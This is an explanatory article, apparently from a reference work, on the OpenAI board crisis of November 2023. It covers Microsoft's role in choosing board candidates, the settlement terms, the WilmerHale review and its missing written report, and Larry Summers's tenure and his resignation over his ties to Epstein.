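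The 97 percent who signed the letter did not necessarily trust Altman, and the letter doesn't show how many did. Some people who held back received calls and messages from colleagues imploring them to sign. Employees with shares stood to lose the tender offer, and perhaps the full value of their shares if OpenAI fell apart. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to stop OpenAI from disintegrating.

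Nor is money a good explanation in every case. Sutskever owned a large stake, but when Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been worried about losing it that weekend, he said he had not. By his own account he feared for the company, and friends worked on him as well. Brockman's wife, Anna, went up to him at the office and pleaded with him to reconsider, telling him that he was a good person and could fix this. (Sutskever had officiated at the Brockmans' wedding.)

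After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes and could have kept Shear in place. But if the signatories had left as they threatened, the three directors would have been overseeing a company with about 25 employees. Toner thought the board could either undo the dismissal, which she called "Control Z", or let the company fall apart.

That Monday evening, Nadella said OpenAI's governance had to change whatever happened. "Surprises are bad," he said, according to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023). He left open whether Microsoft would ask for its own board seats.

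### Who proposed and who vetoed

Bret Taylor was the first new director whose name became public. He had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and, before that, chief technology officer of Facebook. Investors had listed possible directors in case the board stepped down, and the list reportedly included him. By Sunday, several people had told Bloomberg that he would be on the new board.

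OpenAI had considered Taylor for a board seat before the crisis. McCauley, one of the departing directors, testified in a deposition that she had worried then about his deference to Altman.

More is known about the other names because Musk's lawyers obtained a group text conversation from Tuesday 21 November. In it Altman, who was negotiating his return, asked for suggestions from Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. The court first released the messages with the candidates' names blacked out. GeekWire published many of the names after Nadella testified in May 2026.

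| Candidate | Background | Suggested by | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diane Greene | Former chief executive of Google Cloud | Unclear | "Strong, strong no" from Scott; Nadella also objected |
| Bing Gordon | Games executive and venture capitalist, 14 years on Amazon's board | Scott | Nadella objected because of the Amazon ties |
| Belinda Johnson | Former chief operating officer of Airbnb | Unclear | "Great", according to Scott; Nadella liked the message |
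| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Former chief executive of the Gates Foundation | Nadella | Joined the board later |
| Ursula Burns | Former chief executive of Xerox | Nadella | None reported |
| Anne Sweeney | Former president of Disney-ABC Television Group | Smith | None reported |
| Leslie Kilgore | Former chief marketing officer of Netflix | Smith | Scott agreed |
| Amy Rao | Co-chair of Human Rights Watch | Scott | None reported |
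| Emilie Choi | President of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase | Scott | None reported |
| Julia Hartz | Co-founder of Eventbrite | Scott | None reported |
| Ciporra Herman | Former finance chief of the San Francisco 49ers | Scott | None reported |
| Maynard Webb | Former chief executive of LiveOps | Scott | None reported |
| Jeff Weiner | Former chief executive of LinkedIn | Scott | None reported |
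| Kevin Scott | Microsoft's chief technology officer | Himself, "not really serious" | Nadella disliked the idea |

Most of these people had run companies or large parts of them. The two clear vetoes, of Greene and Gordon, were unrelated to competence. Nadella acknowledged on the witness stand that he had objected to them because of their ties to companies that compete with Microsoft in AI. He was judging candidates for a charity's board by Microsoft's commercial interests, although Microsoft had no seat on that board.

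Musk's lawyer also asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he did not think safety was the problem, and that OpenAI needed a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep the company from collapsing. He called the old board's handling of the dismissal "amateur city". This is the most direct evidence of what OpenAI's largest investor wanted from its directors that week. Nadella testified two and a half years later, as the head of a company Musk was suing, but the names in the messages are consistent with his testimony.

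By Tuesday evening Altman had scaled back his proposal. He would return as chief executive without a board seat, and the board would consist of Taylor, D'Angelo and Larry Summers, the Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary. In a text to Nadella that The New Yorker quotes, he asked "would you do this", named the three men and suggested that Taylor run the inquiry into Altman's conduct, writing "and then bret handles the investigation".

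Smith considered Summers smart "but so mercurial" and called the choice too risky. Altman wrote that he would accept Summers, given their conversations and the state of the negotiations, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this". He asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept the choice. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night, and Altman sent him the number.

Altman's wording sounds like a concession, which suggests that Summers was at least partly the other side's choice, though it does not show who first proposed him. Farrow and Marantz report that Taylor and Summers were both selected "after close conversations with Altman", and the texts support this, since Altman had clearly talked to Summers before the deal was done. The departing directors may still have wanted Summers as a counterweight to Taylor, while Altman made sure he could work with Summers before agreeing.

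Musk's lawyers argued that the conversation showed how much influence Microsoft had over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The outcome partly supports Nadella, because none of the people in the table joined the initial board, and Summers got his seat despite Smith's objection. But Altman plainly wanted Microsoft's consent before he closed the deal, which gave the company considerable influence even if it didn't get its own candidates appointed.

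The directors negotiating with Altman had more bargaining power than the staff letter suggests. If electing a new director still took three of the four votes, Altman needed two besides Sutskever's, and at least one had to come from Toner or McCauley. These directors could not keep Altman out without wrecking the company, but they could refuse to install a board that he had chosen alone. They used this power to ask for an investigation of the allegations against him, including that he had pitted executives against one another and concealed financial interests. They also asked for a new board independent enough to oversee the investigation.

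It is much less clear how hard Toner and McCauley pushed for particular people, because the messages that have become public come mainly from Altman, Murati and Microsoft. In 2025, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had any reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, and he said he did not. But Sutskever already wanted Altman back by the time Taylor and Summers joined, so his answer is weak evidence of whether Toner and McCauley were satisfied.

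### The terms of the settlement

OpenAI announced the agreement late on Tuesday in California, and *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) reported it before 2 a.m. in New York. Eight days later, on 29 November, OpenAI published messages from Altman and Taylor with the final arrangements.

Altman had demanded that the four directors who moved against him resign, and three did. He returned as chief executive and Brockman came back to the company, but without their board seats. Altman regained his in March 2024. Until then, he reported to a board with no OpenAI founders or employees on it, unlike the board before his dismissal.

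D'Angelo kept his seat even though he had also voted for the dismissal, so the departures cannot have been meant to punish everyone responsible. His staying gave the departing directors one person on the new board who had seen the evidence. He was also an experienced chief executive and had been discussing Altman's return with Murati since the weekend, which probably made him easier for the other side to accept.

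The settlement removed both researcher directors and McCauley. *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times report syndicated in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, describes McCauley as an adjunct scientist at the Rand Corporation who had worked on technology and AI policy. The initial board consisted of two technology executives and an economist. Taylor promised that a larger board would have experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy", so OpenAI had not publicly given up on safety expertise. The three men responsible for finding directors with that expertise had not made their own careers in AI safety.

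Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Reuters' *Microsoft to take non-voting observer position on OpenAI board* (2023) explained that Microsoft's representative could attend board meetings and see confidential information but could not vote on anything, including the choice of directors. Fortune (2023) cited The Verge's sources as saying that both Altman and Microsoft wanted seats on the larger board that the initial three directors would assemble, but Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want one. The observer seat did solve the problem Nadella had complained about that Monday, because board decisions were much less likely to surprise Microsoft if its representative attended the meetings. Microsoft later gave up the seat.

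The departing directors got their inquiry. Altman wrote that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee an independent review of recent events. On 8 December Taylor announced that he and Summers alone would form the review committee, and that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review. Leaving D'Angelo off made sense, because his vote was among the things the lawyers had to examine. But Taylor and Summers had both taken part in the negotiations that brought Altman back. In his message about the review, Altman had thanked them, along with Chesky and the former director Will Hurd, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis.

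## The WilmerHale review and the dispute over its findings

WilmerHale spent three months on the inquiry that the departing directors had asked for. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the firm had finished, that the board had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and that Altman would rejoin the board. The company published only a few paragraphs summarizing the findings.

### How the review worked

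Taylor and Summers were the members of what OpenAI called the Special Committee. They interviewed several leading law firms before choosing Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale. OpenAI announced the choice in December 2023.

The lawyers examined the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. According to OpenAI, they evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, and others they identified themselves. They reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens" of interviews with former directors, executives, the old board's advisers and other witnesses. OpenAI did not give the exact number of interviews, name the witnesses or list the issues. The document count is hard to interpret because a single email or chat message can count as a document.

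WilmerHale's client was the committee, made up of Taylor and Summers. They hired the firm, gave it its resources and authority, heard several briefings on its progress and conclusions, and decided what the findings meant for Altman. They also released the summary, so outsiders know the findings only through the committee's account. The committee made its recommendation to a board on which Taylor and Summers held two of the three seats.

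Companies often investigate a chief executive through a committee of directors and an outside law firm. The chief executive less often has a say in who sits on the committee, as Altman did in November.

Altman ran the company throughout the review, so employees who spoke to the lawyers were giving evidence about their current boss. Murati, the source of most of Sutskever's screenshots, was once again his chief technology officer. If staff feared retaliation as much as Toner has said, some may have held back. The committee could have asked Altman to step aside for three months, but this was hardly realistic after nearly the whole staff had threatened to quit unless he returned.

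### The published findings

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to the events of 17 November. It also found that the directors' public statement that day accurately described their decision and their reasons.

According to the summary, the directors did not dismiss Altman because they were worried about the safety or security of OpenAI's products. Nor were they reacting to how fast the company was working, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners.

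WilmerHale criticized how the directors had dismissed Altman. It found that they had believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without giving key stakeholders notice, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. The firm concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

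Sutskever's later testimony about a rushed process and unchecked claims bears out these criticisms.

The finding about trust is much less informative, because the directors would have stopped trusting Altman if he had repeatedly lied to them, but also if Sutskever and Murati had persuaded them of things that were untrue. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm’s review rips*, pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust.

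On a call with reporters, Taylor called the matter "simply a breakdown in trust" and said the review had concluded that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). The published summary does not use the words "good faith", so the departing directors received that credit only in Taylor's remarks.

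The directors had said that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them, and WilmerHale accepted that this was their real reason for firing him. This finding counts against the theories that they were secretly acting for effective altruism or for Anthropic, but it does not establish that they were right about Altman.

### What "did not mandate removal" leaves open

WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct left the directors free to keep or dismiss him as they judged best. Directors have this discretion in most cases of misconduct. In a clear-cut case, such as a chief executive stealing from a charity, their duty to the charity obliges them to act.

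The range is wide enough that it could include both a chief executive who was merely hard to work with and one who routinely misled his board. The finding therefore does not establish whether Altman lied to the directors or whether they were wise to dismiss him. It also did not determine whether the new board should keep him, since the new directors were free to decide either way too.

OpenAI did not explain what standard WilmerHale had applied. The 2016 bylaws allowed the board to dismiss a chief executive without cause, but that rule never required a dismissal, so the standard presumably came from the directors' duties to the nonprofit. The rule also makes it unsurprising that WilmerHale found the board had acted within its discretion, because almost any dismissal the board voted on properly would fall within it.

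Gerut wrote that the review found the board should not have fired Altman. WilmerHale concluded only that the board was not obliged to fire him, so the decision could still have been right.

David Schizer, a law professor who testified for Musk, set a more demanding standard. He told the jury that a nonprofit's board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and that AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, The Mendocino Voice reported. He also said that if Musk's lawyers could prove Altman had failed to give the board complete and reliable information, that failure was unacceptable. Even on those assumed facts, Schizer's view is compatible with WilmerHale's, because a board can find a chief executive's conduct unacceptable and respond with a warning or closer supervision rather than dismissal.

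### Altman's return to the board

The November settlement made Altman chief executive again but kept him off the board. After hearing WilmerHale's findings, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the decision to rehire him and Brockman. By then Altman had been back for more than three months, and reversing the decision would have risked a second staff revolt.

The board endorsed it, and OpenAI (2024) announced Altman's return as a director together with the appointment of three new ones. (Gerut reported that Brockman would rejoin the board too, but OpenAI's announcement gives a seat only to Altman.)

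"We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said. If he was speaking for the initial board, this included D'Angelo, who had served on the old board, received Sutskever's memo and voted to dismiss Altman. That history makes D'Angelo's support better evidence in Altman's favour than Taylor's or Summers's. But he had already accepted Altman's return in November, when the alternative was to lose most of the company's staff.

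OpenAI's directors elected one another, so the seat gave Altman a vote on who joined the board next. The board now had seven directors. If the old majority rule still applied, four of Altman's six colleagues would have had to vote to remove him again.

At the same time, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors, and more board committees, including one on mission and strategy. The conflict-of-interest policy and the hotline match complaints from the old board. Toner said that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that executives had long felt uncomfortable sharing their experiences of him. WilmerHale may have taken those complaints seriously, though OpenAI did not say what had prompted the changes.

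### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley responded in The Economist on 26 May 2024. They stood by the dismissal, citing the board's duty to provide independent oversight and protect OpenAI's mission, according to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). They argued more broadly that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Time (2024) quotes them as writing that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable", however good a company's intentions, especially when there are immense profits to be made. They saw Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as signs that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance was failing.

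They were writing during a bad month for the company. Former employees had revealed exit agreements that put their vested equity at risk, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, said he had given up his equity to avoid being bound by one. In a response quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it and should have. So when OpenAI opened a whistleblower hotline in March, it still had exit terms that discouraged people from speaking after they left.

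Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist four days later, rejecting the two women's account of events at OpenAI. In the passages that *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reproduces, they wrote that the former board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve, and that they had first commissioned an external review. They argued that the reviewers had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reported that they also defended him from their own experience, calling him "highly forthcoming".

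The two sides disagreed mostly about whether Altman had been honest and whether OpenAI's board could supervise him. They were closer on regulation. Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation and said OpenAI had discussed it with government officials.

Taylor and Summers did commission the review, but they left out that the departing directors had made an inquiry one of their terms for resigning. Their use of the findings on safety is a bigger problem. WilmerHale concluded that the four directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, but a finding about their motives cannot show that there was no reason for concern. Toner herself had already said that the dismissal was about trust.

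The 2026 testimony also makes it harder to separate trust from safety. McCauley told the jury, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." A director who doubts what the chief executive says about safety reviews is concerned about both his honesty and safety. WilmerHale's finding can still be correct if it means that no particular product had alarmed the directors, but the summary does not mention that OpenAI's chief technology officer thought Altman had misled her about a safety procedure.

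Taylor and Summers's praise of Altman as "highly forthcoming" covers only the six months after his return. For more than three of those months, they were overseeing an inquiry into him, which gave him good reason to be open with them. Their praise is therefore weak evidence of how he had treated the previous board.

Taylor again praised Altman's conduct when he testified for the defence in May 2026, according to Particle News' *Nadella backs OpenAI's profit pivot as Sutskever details case against Altman*. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reported that when Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he answered, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." This answer helps neither side, because almost anyone could say the same under oath.

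The verdict also does little to settle the dispute over the review's findings. An advisory jury found for OpenAI after the company argued that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported.

WilmerHale's findings partly support Toner and McCauley's argument about self-governance. The firm found that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman and described their reasons accurately. But employees, investors and Microsoft, many with money at stake, forced them to reverse the decision within days. Because the directors lost their authority when they used it, it was not much of a check on the company.

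But WilmerHale also found that the directors had dismissed Altman without a full inquiry and without notifying key stakeholders. A better-prepared board might have kept its decision in place, so one badly executed dismissal cannot show that no AI company can govern itself. The review itself better supports Toner and McCauley's argument, because OpenAI's board investigated the chief executive through a committee he had accepted and then told the public very little about what it learned.

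The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the departing directors' good faith in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argued that they must have wanted OpenAI to survive, because they gave up their seats and restored Altman when the alternative was to let the company dissolve. Marcus thought they would have acted differently if they had seen a safety problem grave enough to justify the end of OpenAI. Although he was a critic of Taylor and Summers, his view on this point was close to WilmerHale's finding about the directors' motives.

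### The missing report

Toner and McCauley also complained in The Economist that OpenAI had not made the investigation's report available to "employees, the press or the public", as Transformer noted. Their complaint implied that there was a report, and OODA Loop had also stated in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted one.

In April 2026 Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that WilmerHale had delivered its findings orally and that there was no written report. People close to the review told them that it was designed to limit disclosure. In an interview published as *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said some people inside OpenAI felt that things had been "deliberately not documented". He contrasted the oral briefings with the reports WilmerHale had produced on the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

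According to thezvi's summary of the New Yorker's account, Taylor and Summers concentrated on narrow claims about possible crimes and looked for a way to "acquit" Altman, instead of examining his past conduct as promised. OpenAI had described a much broader inquiry into management and governance.

The published findings give the critics some support. WilmerHale ruled out several reasons for the dismissal, including concerns about product safety, the company's finances and its statements to investors and customers, all of which could expose a company to lawsuits or regulators. OpenAI published no comparable finding on whether Altman's statements to his own board were true, although that was the directors' complaint. The lawyers may have examined the question and told the committee the answer, but outsiders cannot find out without a written report.

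Lawyers involved in the review defended it to The New Yorker, and a director who later joined the board saw no need for a written report. There are good reasons to avoid one. Opponents in a lawsuit may try to obtain it, and Musk's case has since made many private messages public. A detailed report could also have identified employees who had criticized a chief executive they still worked for. But these are mainly reasons to keep a report confidential, and they explain less well why the directors themselves had none to read.

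The lack of a written report became a practical problem as the board grew. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his reinstatement had received the oral briefings. A person with direct knowledge of the situation called this "an absolute, outright lie". That person is anonymous, and Altman stated only what he believed, so he may have been mistaken. If there had been a written report, it would hardly have mattered who attended the briefings, because any new director could have asked for a copy.

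Many current and former employees told Farrow and Marantz that the lack of disclosure had shocked them. Some board members said that continuing doubts about the review could create, in the words of one, "a need for another investigation". Of the two directors who had overseen the first investigation, Taylor still chaired the board, but Summers had left in November 2025.

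## Larry Summers as a director, 2023 to 2025

Summers spent two years on OpenAI's board and was the only university professor among the three directors who took over in November 2023. He had been chief economist of the World Bank, Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton, president of Harvard and director of the National Economic Council under Barack Obama. He had also won the John Bates Clark medal, one of the highest honours in economics, but had no record of research on AI safety.

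He also had a long career in business. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid him $5.2 million in 2008 for working one day a week, according to Axios' *Who is Larry Summers, the controversial pick to join OpenAI's board* (2023). When he joined OpenAI, he was already a director of Jack Dorsey's payments company Block, the software company Skillsoft and the property-technology company Doma Holdings, as Confino (2023) reported in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*. Sutskever later called the old board inexperienced "in board matters", a criticism that did not apply to Summers. Describing him only as an academic who replaced other academics would therefore understate how much the board had changed.

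### A scholar, a Washington figure or a mediator

Summers declined to tell Axios why he had joined the board, how long he meant to stay or what he hoped to achieve. The texts from the negotiations show that Altman was willing to accept him, but not what anyone thought he would contribute. Most of the evidence for that comes from reporters.

News reports on Summers's appointment mostly pointed to his connections. The day after the settlement, Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Jumps to Center of AI Stage With OpenAI Board Seat* (2023) stressed his "deep ties to Wall Street and Washington" and predicted that he would recruit a fuller board and sort out the company's governance. Lopez's CNN report, *Economist Larry Summers joins the board of OpenAI*, listed his experience in politics, on corporate boards and as president of Harvard. Two years later, in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over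 Epstein ties*, Metz (2025) wrote that Summers had been a "marquee appointment", nominated for his ties to Wall Street and Washington.

His first remarks fit this view. On 1 December 2023 he said on television that OpenAI must be a "corporation with a conscience" and be ready to cooperate with officials on regulation, national security and the development of technology. When the interviewer asked whether he had a plan for governing the company safely, he replied, "I've been on the job two days," according to Bloomberg's *Larry Summers Says OpenAI Technology ‘Extraordinarily Important’* (2023).

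The case that OpenAI wanted a scholar of AI is much weaker. Before 2023, Summers had made only a few public comments on the subject, mostly about jobs. In 2018 he disputed Treasury Secretary Steve Mnuchin's claim that AI would not replace American workers for 50 to 100 years. A month after ChatGPT's release, he said it might be the most important general-purpose technology since the wheel or fire. In April 2023 he predicted that it was "coming for the cognitive class" and would take over diagnosis from doctors before it changed the work of nurses. He made these points in a newspaper column, television interviews and social media posts. His research paper on AI and employment came out after he joined the board.

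Summers seems to have been a compromise choice, but neither Bloomberg nor Axios reported that he had acted as a mediator by carrying proposals between the two sides. He was probably chosen as a Washington and Wall Street figure whom both sides could accept, and his standing as an economist helped.

Greg Lau, who advises companies on their boards, told MacLellan (2023, *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*) that Summers and Taylor would bring "a sense of order", but that the board also needed people who understood AI and the debate about its direction.

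Other critics objected to Summers himself. Jeff Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government. In *Larry Summers’ Ascent to OpenAI Board is Awful News for Humanity* (2023), he said the appointment showed that OpenAI was "unserious about the interests of humanity", and he attacked Summers's enthusiasm for cryptocurrency. Axios noted that Summers had led the Treasury's campaign in the 1990s to deregulate derivatives, which played a central part in the 2008 financial crisis. This is relevant to his suitability to oversee OpenAI because he had argued against controls on a fast-growing and poorly understood product.

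He also had a possible conflict of interest. He had been a special adviser to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz since 2011, and Confino reported that the firm had invested in OpenAI. Bloomberg noted that he had not been publicly involved in the firm's recent investments. Neither account establishes whether the firm still paid him. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI counted eight of its nine directors as independent. The ninth was almost certainly Altman, so OpenAI must have counted Summers as independent. But the form's test for independence mainly covers pay from the charity and business dealings with it, so a director who advises one of the company's investors can still pass.

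### His work on the board

Summers's best-documented work as a director was overseeing the WilmerHale review with Taylor. He also backed Altman's return to the board and defended him in The Economist.

Summers gave the best account of the rest of his work in an October 2024 interview with the podcaster Joseph Walker, *Larry Summers — AGI and the Next Industrial Revolution* (Walker, 2024). He said he spent about a day a week on OpenAI, partly learning about the technology and partly on the "governance challenges and issues" of a company whose revenue and value had grown extremely fast. He called those issues part of his "concern and remit" but did not say what they were.

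OpenAI's 2024 tax return gave a lower figure for Summers's time. According to Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc*, which republishes data from the return, he worked five hours a week as a director and received no pay. The return lists the same five hours for Taylor, D'Angelo and three other directors, so the figure looks like a standard entry, and Summers's own estimate is probably more accurate.

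Summers admitted that he had known little about the models. He said he had once considered an equation with 60 coefficients a large model, and now had to think about hundreds of billions of parameters. He wanted to understand the models as a layperson can, and compared this to learning physics without the mathematics of tensors. When Altman asked whether he would like to learn to program them, he said he was too old. He watched online tutorials, read blogs and talked to people at OpenAI. He also recommended the writings of Susan Athey and Sendhil Mullainathan, economists who explain machine learning to readers trained in statistics.

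This was a sensible way for a busy economist to learn, but it meant he relied partly on the company to understand what he was overseeing. The outside directors of 2023 had relied on Altman in a similar way. Summers had more experience questioning executives than they did, but he would still have found it hard to tell whether an OpenAI researcher was giving him a fair account of a safety test.

Walker pointed out that if OpenAI built AGI, Summers would be one of nine people deciding whether it had done so. Summers did not dispute this, and compared AI with the beginning of the nuclear age, when a sensible outsider would have talked to physicists, military strategists and doctors. A director can take expert advice in this way, as long as some of the experts do not work for the company.

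Outsiders cannot tell how much Summers influenced the board. He helped choose the directors who joined in 2024, but which candidates he proposed or opposed is not public. In its tax return, OpenAI described the creation of the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and identified Zico Kolter as its chair. Its description of the year's achievements does not mention Summers. He may have argued hard for or against particular safety measures in board meetings, but his public remarks do not show whether he did.

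### Public statements on AI, jobs and regulation

As a director, Summers talked mostly about the economy. In March 2024, he told an audience in Hong Kong that with new technology, things take longer to happen than people expect, and then happen faster than they thought possible (Fortune, 2024). He repeated this rule of thumb to Walker.

*Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) applies the first half of that rule to employment. It uses census data going back to 1880 to measure how quickly the mix of American occupations changes, comparing how much each occupation's share of all jobs moved in different periods. The paper found that 1990 to 2017 was the most stable period in the series, despite the arrival of the internet. Farming employed about 40 percent of workers at the start of the twentieth century and employs less than 2 percent now, but the decline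 took decades.

The three economists also found signs that change had recently sped up. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although the economy had added more than 19 million jobs. They called this suggestive evidence of disruption by AI, by which they meant the older predictive systems that online shops use to set prices and manage stock. They thought it was too early to see any direct effect of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

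The paper's forecast for office workers was milder than Summers's remark about the cognitive class. *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), the version first published for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, concluded that in the near term AI would do more to raise firms' expectations of knowledge workers than to replace them. The two predictions can both be true if they concern different periods, and at the end of 2023 Summers had said that he stood by his remark.

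Summers, one of the paper's authors, sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market* (2025) mentioned his board seat. The paper's title page lists only his Harvard and research-bureau affiliations, with a notice that at least one author had disclosed further relationships online. The paper's finding that disruption has been slow does not obviously favour OpenAI, and it rests on public data that other economists can check.

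Summers told Walker that AI could well speed up economic growth, but he found a tenfold acceleration hard to imagine because some things, such as constructing a building, can be sped up only so much. Walker also asked why growth rates might not keep rising every year. Summers answered that when a sector grows very quickly, its product usually becomes cheaper, and unless people buy far more of it, the sector's share of the economy shrinks. Lighting, for example, improved by 8 to 10 percent a year for decades. Candlemaking was a significant industry in the nineteenth century, but nobody now thinks of lighting as an important part of the economy. As the fast-growing sectors' share shrinks, overall growth increasingly depends on activities that AI cannot speed up, such as time spent with other people.

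Summers was just as unconvinced by pessimistic forecasts. Walker cited an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize, that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.6 percent over ten years. Summers objected that Acemoglu had left out faster scientific progress and better decisions.

In June 2024, Summers said that stopping AI development would give ground to America's potential adversaries, but that safe use required strong regulation, according to Benzinga's *Larry Summers Says Halting AI Would Be To 'Cede Field To Potential Adversaries' Of US*. He told Walker that he would not rule out nationalizing parts of the industry but did not favour it as the main policy. He argued that the government had directed the moon landing without nationalizing the work and had never needed to nationalize computing. He wanted officials to stay close to AI companies and know what they were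 doing, but he warned against setting up one fixed structure that could later turn out to be wrong.

A weakness of his argument for flexibility is that it leaves a company's own board with much of the responsibility for restraining the company while officials wait to learn which rules work. OpenAI's directors had recently failed to uphold a decision they had made.

Summers and Walker hardly discussed safety in the narrower sense. Summers said AI might have greater consequences than any earlier technology because it could improve itself, which is also a common reason for worrying about it. But neither man discussed how OpenAI should test its models or keep them under control. Walker had said he wanted to concentrate on economics, so the omission is weak evidence of what interested Summers as a director.

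### The company's structure

The biggest governance decision of Summers's tenure was the October 2025 restructuring, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Summers had defended this kind of company a year earlier, when Walker asked how such a change would affect OpenAI's incentives.

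Summers said that a public benefit corporation can have all the same incentives to behave responsibly as a nonprofit. He said that nonprofits can also be swayed by commercial motives, citing nonprofit hospitals as an example. He added that the law limits how far a nonprofit can control a for-profit company, and that OpenAI needed a structure that could credibly raise capital.

The hospital example gives good reason to doubt that charitable status guarantees good behaviour, but his argument also needed a reason to expect better from a company with shareholders, and the example gives none. His legal point also looks weaker in hindsight, because the OpenAI Foundation kept control of the business after the restructuring. His strongest argument was the need for capital, which had been OpenAI's reason for creating a for-profit arm in 2019.

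Summers said less once the matter became contentious. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The next day, Summers said that as a director he had received no formal communication about the bid. When asked whether it could complicate the restructuring, he said the company would respond if the board received an offer (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Director Larry Summers Says He Has Not Received Musk Bid*, 2025).

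OpenAI later became the kind of company he had defended. That doesn't prove he persuaded anyone, since Altman and the investors had their own reasons to want it. The interview is evidence of his opinion in October 2024, but his part in the negotiations that followed is unknown.

### Resignation and its aftermath

Summers left OpenAI because of his friendship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in 2019. The friendship was already public when Summers joined. Axios mentioned it in a profile of him the day after the settlement and noted that his name was in the flight logs of Epstein's private jet.

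In November 2025 the House Oversight Committee released a large set of documents from Jeffrey Epstein's estate, including his emails with Summers. The emails showed that the two men had stayed friendly long after Epstein pleaded guilty in 2008 to soliciting prostitution from an underage girl. Hutchinson (2025), in *Larry Summers resigns from OpenAI board in wake of Epstein email revelations*, reported that no survivor had accused Summers of wrongdoing and that no public evidence suggested he had taken part in Epstein's crimes.

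On 17 November 2025, Summers said he was "deeply ashamed" and took responsibility for continuing to communicate with Epstein. He said he would keep teaching but would step back from public commitments in order to "rebuild trust and repair relationships with the people closest to me" (Fortune, *Larry Summers to step back from public commitments*, 2025).

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board on Wednesday 19 November and said this was in line with Monday's announcement. He said he was grateful to have served and "excited about the potential of the company". The board said it respected his decision and appreciated "his many contributions and the perspective he brought to the Board".

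Nothing in these statements suggests a dispute about oversight, and the timing makes one very unlikely. That week he also gave up or lost positions at the Center for American Progress, the Center for Global Development, Yale's Budget Lab, Bloomberg TV and the New York Times (Kruesi and Ramer, 2025, *Harvard students capture Larry Summers insisting ‘it’s very important to fulfill my teaching obligations’*). A dispute inside OpenAI could not explain those departures. The other directors may have pressed him to leave, but the emails would be the obvious reason.

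Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had left the board after challenging the chief executive, but Summers had supported him. Summers's exit is therefore not evidence that investors or management had become unwilling to have an economist on the board.

Harvard had completed an inquiry in 2020 into Epstein's links with people at the university, and it reopened the inquiry on the day Summers left OpenAI. The day before, Summers had told his students that he thought it important to keep teaching, but he went on leave that month, as Binkley (2026) noted in *Larry Summers will resign from teaching at Harvard*.

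On 25 February 2026 Harvard announced that Summers had resigned as co-director of a Kennedy School centre on business and government and would retire from his professorship at the end of the academic year. Boston 25 News' *Former Harvard president Larry Summers resigns from teaching over Epstein ties* (2026) described this as following a review, but Harvard called the review "ongoing" in its statement and did not announce any finding about his conduct.

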